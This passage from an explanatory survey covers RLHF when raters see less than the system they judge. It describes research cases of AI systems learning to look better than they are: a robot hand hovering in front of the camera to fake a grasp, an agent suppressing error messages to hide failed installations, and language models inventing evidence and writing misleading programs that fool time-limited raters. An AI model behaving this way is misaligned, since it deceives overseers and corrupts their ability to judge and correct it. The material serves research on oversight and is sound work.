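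Direct practice at correcting errors worked less well. Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified corrections. The students learned to predict the corrections but recovered from errors no better than after ordinary self-distillation. Training only on corrections lowered accuracy on competition problems by 7.3 points in one model and 2.4 in another. The recovery test had only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the models could already solve most of them.

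Developers can also give the teacher something other than the solution. Robert and Qader borrow a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student can work it out from what it observes. They cite a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher read a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Its students scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher had the reference solution.

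Robert and Qader rank the final answer alone as the riskiest form of help, which agrees with Li and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues, however, found that the answer alone did less damage than a full solution. The two groups used different training objectives and practice lengths, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

The rule is better suited to tasks that involve looking things up. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a student model using stronger models whose developers show the models' actions but hide their reasoning. In a simulated shop, a record of those actions might show that the stronger model used an email address to find a customer's number and then opened the order. The student doesn't have this record when it acts, but it can make the same searches and read the results.

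Their method, π-Distill, trains teacher and student together in one network. The teacher sees the stronger model's actions and earns reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for behaving in ways the student finds unlikely. This resembles the way Messikommer and colleagues adapted their robot teachers. The student learns from the teacher's attempts, weighted by how well they turned out. If $J_T$ and $J_S$ are the two objectives, the network maximises

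$$J = \alpha J_T + (1-\alpha) J_S, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

On travel planning and customer service, π-Distill did better than the usual method of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that method had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation with an added reward for success, and it beat the usual method in some cases. The reward helps correct a teacher's bad advice, because the student gets it only by completing the task with the information it has.

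## Raters who see less than the system they judge

Developers also train AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. Judging a result is often easier than demonstrating it, but raters can miss things too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video, so raters approved.

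*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, presents the method behind this robot. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. The software fits a reward function to these choices, and the robot learns to earn that reward through reinforcement learning. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers now use the same approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models.

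Suppose raters value a real grasp of a ball at 10 units and a hand hovering in front of it at nothing. The two look the same on video, and raters give either one a 0.9 probability of being a real grasp, so they rate both at 9. If the robot manages a real grasp in 60 per cent of attempts and a convincing hover in 95 per cent, and raters give visible failures nothing, then the average rating is 5.4 for trying to grasp and 8.55 for trying to hover.

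The raters wanted the ball in the hand. The training process inferred that they were just as happy with the hand in front of the ball, because they had chosen clips where that happened. Like the walker who didn't know that the noodle shop was closed, the raters had a false belief, which the learner treated as a preference.

### Comparing what raters believe happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this mistake into a mathematical model. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in one attempt, $G(\tau)$ its true value to the rater, and $o$ what the rater saw of it. The rater has a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about what happened, and values the observation at its expected worth,

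$$V(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau).$$

Faced with two observations, the rater chooses between their values $V$ by the Boltzmann model. Standard RLHF treats this choice as if it compared the true values $G$ of the two attempts. If $O(\tau)$ is the observation that $\tau$ produces, the software therefore learns the value $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = V(O(\tau))$, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise

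$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\right].$$

This is how good the policy's behaviour looks, whereas $J(\pi)$ is how good it is. The two agree if raters know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly. A rater who knew that this robot nearly always hovers wouldn't be fooled by the video. But policies change throughout training, so raters rarely know exactly which one they are judging.

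For each attempt, the rater's overestimate is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimate is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues use their averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with the best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: raters overestimate the policy more, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification**: raters underestimate the policy less, but it does worse.

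Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps, but the student spends the whole hour showing how much work it was.

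They prove that, whatever the raters believe, a policy trained this way must show at least one of the two faults under certain conditions. Each state must always produce the same observation, and training must have unlimited comparisons and find a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. That policy must not be truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ it is compared with must not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.

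The reason is short. Because $G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$, averaging over a policy's attempts gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Compared with $\pi^*$, the trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. Either $\bar E^+$ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ has fallen, which is overjustification. The theorem sets no minimum size for this change, so it could be slight.

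### An installation that fails quietly

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent first installs a driver, worth 1. It can then stop or try to install a second package, worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Raters dislike a hidden failure $r$ units more than an open one.

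If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The table shows the average results for $r = 1$ in two cases, one with an easy-going rater and one with a suspicious rater and a package that rarely installs.

| What the agent does after the driver | True value: 50% success | As it looks: $p_H = 0.5$ | True value: 10% success | As it looks: $p_H = 0.9$ |
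|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, training selects the agent that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Including the driver, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5. But when the log doesn't mention the package, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−5) or stopped (1). The rater therefore values that log at −2 and prefers it to one that shows an error.

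The agent hides errors whenever $p_H < 5/(5+r)$, which here means whenever suspicion is below 83 per cent. If raters minded hidden failures more, with $r = 5$, suspicion just over 50 per cent would stop the agent from hiding errors.

More suspicion doesn't always help. In the second situation the agent should stop, because the package will probably fail to install. But a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training selects an agent that attempts the installation with errors visible. This agent fails nine times out of ten and gets less reward than it would by stopping, but the rater can see that it hid nothing. Giving up reward to make a better impression on the rater in this way is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary RLHF won't produce an agent that stops, no matter how suspicious the rater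 is.

### Telling the learner what raters believe

Adding beliefs to the model worked for the student looking for a food truck, and it is possible here too. If the software has $B$, it can search for a goal that explains the raters' choices given what they believed rather than what happened.

Sometimes this determines the goal completely. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the log reports failures but says nothing when the second package installs successfully, unless the agent asks for a long report that the rater would rather not read. A short log could therefore mean success or that the agent stopped. Suppose that the rater thinks success is 90 per cent likely and values the short log at 5.5. Comparisons between logs that leave no doubt show that stopping after the first package is worth 1. The value $x$ of a quiet success then follows from

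$$0.9x + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5, \qquad x = 6.$$

The software's assumption about the belief doesn't need to be exact. If it assumed 80 per cent instead of 90, it would infer 6.6. Lang and colleagues prove that if feedback would determine the goal given the correct belief, small enough errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred goal. But a large error can change the result a lot. If the software assumed 10 per cent, it would infer 46.

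In the example with hidden errors, when the second package installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The raters' choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the raters think each is. If they think both are equally likely, their choices fit the true values, 10 for each, but they also fit 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for one with messages suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair of values would suppress messages every time. No amount of feedback on these logs can rule out that pair, even with a perfect model of the raters.

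Lang and colleagues simulated four situations, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and RLHF with the correct belief model chose the right one in three. It failed in one situation because the feedback fit more than one goal. The same ambiguity was present in another situation, where the researchers attribute its success to luck. They also show that some of the goals that fit the feedback lead to policies even worse than the one that looks best to the raters.

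### Beliefs about a few features

A rater reading thousands of lines of log doesn't have a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it more realistic that people judge a few features, such as whether a program is valid, simple or open to attack. Each feature has a weight $w$ that says how much the rater likes it. If $\lambda(\tau)$ lists the features an outcome has and $\epsilon(o)$ those the rater believes it has, then

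$$G(\tau) = \lambda(\tau)\cdot w, \qquad V(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot w.$$

The learner works out $w$ from the ratings and the believed features, and then applies it to the true features.

In one of their examples, a rater judges blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Suppose valid code adds 2 to a block's value and a flaw subtracts 5. The rater gives the block with the missed flaw a 2. If the rater notices no flaws in the other blocks, the ratings contain no information about flaws, and a goal that rewards flaws fits the ratings as well as the true goal does. But suppose the rater notices a flaw in another valid block and rates it −3. A learner that knows which flaw the rater noticed can infer that a flaw subtracts 5, and correct the first rating from 2 to −3. A learner that assumes the rater noticed both flaws has two different ratings for blocks with the same features. Its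 best fit is their average, −0.5, which halves the apparent penalty for a flaw to 2.5.

Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the goal if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature lists that raters believe they see somewhere. To meet this condition, raters must sometimes notice each kind of problem, but they don't need to catch every instance.

Background knowledge can make up for some of what raters can't see. In a small grid world based on the robot hand, the goal is to press a button, but raters see the scene from one side and can't tell how far away the hand is. Some layouts look identical to their mirror images, so the learner could add a reward for pressing in one layout and subtract the same amount in its mirror image without changing any rating. This ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that raters value mirrored layouts equally and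 that only pressing can earn reward.

### Who knows what raters believe?

All of this requires knowing what raters believe. Ratings alone can't provide that knowledge, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann gave for preferences and rationality. In the code example, someone has to know that the rater missed one flaw and caught the other, and anyone who knew that could have corrected the rating.

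Lang and Forré relax the requirement by letting the software use a substitute for the true belief model, as long as the substitute can express every combination of goal and feedback that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model, where other researchers have found simple, linear representations of many human concepts.

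The substitute also has to miss what the raters miss. Lang and Forré call this "the most speculative part of our proposal" and suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a prompted model may write what a rater would say while its internal activity still registers the flaw, and a learner that used this activity would again underestimate how bad a flaw is. The evidence they cite is mixed. In some studies, researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that a statement was false even when the model asserted it, but a model trained to predict people's behaviour developed internal activity that predicted their brain activity. An earlier version of the model might also miss flaws, but not necessarily the same ones as the raters.

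The problem is easier when raters lack information that nobody could infer from what the raters saw. The reward model can then train on exactly what they saw and receive the full record only when it scores the policy. This avoids simulating a rater's limited understanding, but the reward model has to generalise from partial records to full ones. Lang and Forré present these ideas as preliminary and report no experiments.

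### Raters with three minutes

Raters can also miss things in front of them because they lack time to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on people in two tasks. In the first, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in that time, and a language model argued for one of the answers. In the second, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

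The raters judged each model before and after RLHF without knowing which version they saw. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' judgements substantially.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
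|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

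The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to argue more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. One of these passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed a rater's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled raters far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward came from an automatic substitute for raters that gave credit for passing the two simplest tests. Its judgments matched the raters' almost as well as the raters' matched each other's.

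These tasks also go beyond the theory of Lang and colleagues, which assumes that what raters see depends only on the state of the world. A language model that argues for its own output writes part of what the raters see, which gives it more ways to look good.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some mistakes become obvious later. If raters had asked the robot to lift its hand, they would have seen the ball stay on the table. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that give advice. In its main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer gets 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature they need, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying a suitable one.

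Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot disappoints the customer, who buys nothing. A chatbot that claims two of them have it gets a better immediate rating, but the customer ends up with a true benefit of −1. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true benefit fell below zero. When raters learned how the purchase had turned out before giving their ratings, both satisfaction and true benefit rose.

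The customer doesn't have to actually buy a television, because an AI model can simulate what the customer would do and what would follow. The rater judges after seeing the result. The simulation may contain errors, but they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the chatbot can influence a rater's own forecast.

A language model played both the customer and the rater in the training experiments. In a separate study with real people, participants did better and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained with hindsight. The approach also depends on an outcome that reveals the truth soon enough. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first evening, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and a simulation that doesn't include the flaw can't reveal it either.

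### When an assistant has good reasons to hide something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that forbidding a system to reduce what people can see can make it less helpful. The paper studies an assistant that shares the person's goals completely but has to learn what they are, when both see only part of the world. It gives three reasons why even this assistant sometimes does best by withholding information that it could have shown without giving anything up.

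1. **To pass on something it knows.** Suppose an assistant has found that one of three programs crashes on the user's computer but has no way to say so. It can hide that program's page, and a user who understands the signal will avoid it.
2. **To learn what the person wants.** If one program is free and another expensive, the user may take the free one whatever she thinks of the two, just as the closed bus stop made the woman's choice uninformative. Hiding the prices makes her choice reveal her tastes.
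3. **To prevent mistakes.** Suppose one program is worth 5 units, and another is worth 4 or −6 with equal probability. With $\beta = 1$, a user who can see that the second is worth 4 still picks it 27 per cent of the time. One who can't see its value expects −1 and almost never picks it.

The second reason no longer applies if the user can tell the assistant her preferences or plays optimally. For the first, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an equally good pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the user observes. But the user may then have to follow an unnatural code.

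A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs when the assistant hides things. The raters of the robot hand did not know its policy. Their robot also earned reward for their approval, whereas the assistant in this theory earns reward only when the person does well.

### Better tools for raters

OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that with the lines, raters mistake a hover for a grasp only 5 per cent of the time and recognise a real grasp 95 per cent of the time. Hovering then earns 0.5 on average and grasping earns 5.7, so training favours the real grasp. This fix did not require a model of the raters' beliefs, because the lines made those beliefs more accurate.

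For text and code, the tool may be another AI system. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In later debate studies, two models argued for opposite answers, and training the models to be more persuasive made human judges better at identifying the right answer. A single persuasive model made Wen and colleagues' raters worse at this, presumably because no one argued the other side.

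The system in training can also adapt to the tools raters use to check its work. The students who judged programs could run tests, but the trained model's wrong programs passed them. Wen and colleagues note that most work on assisting raters, except the study by Saunders and colleagues, hasn't tested the assistance on errors that mislead people. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the system about what it knows, but how to get reliable answers was still unsolved when they wrote.

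Raters could also examine the full record of a random sample of cases. In the first installation example, a rater would score a hidden failure at −2 from the log alone and −5 from the full record, while an open failure scores −4. If training averages these scores, raters would have to check more than two thirds of the cases before hiding a failure scored worse than showing it. If they also subtracted another 20 units for each hidden failure they found, checking about 9 per cent would be enough.
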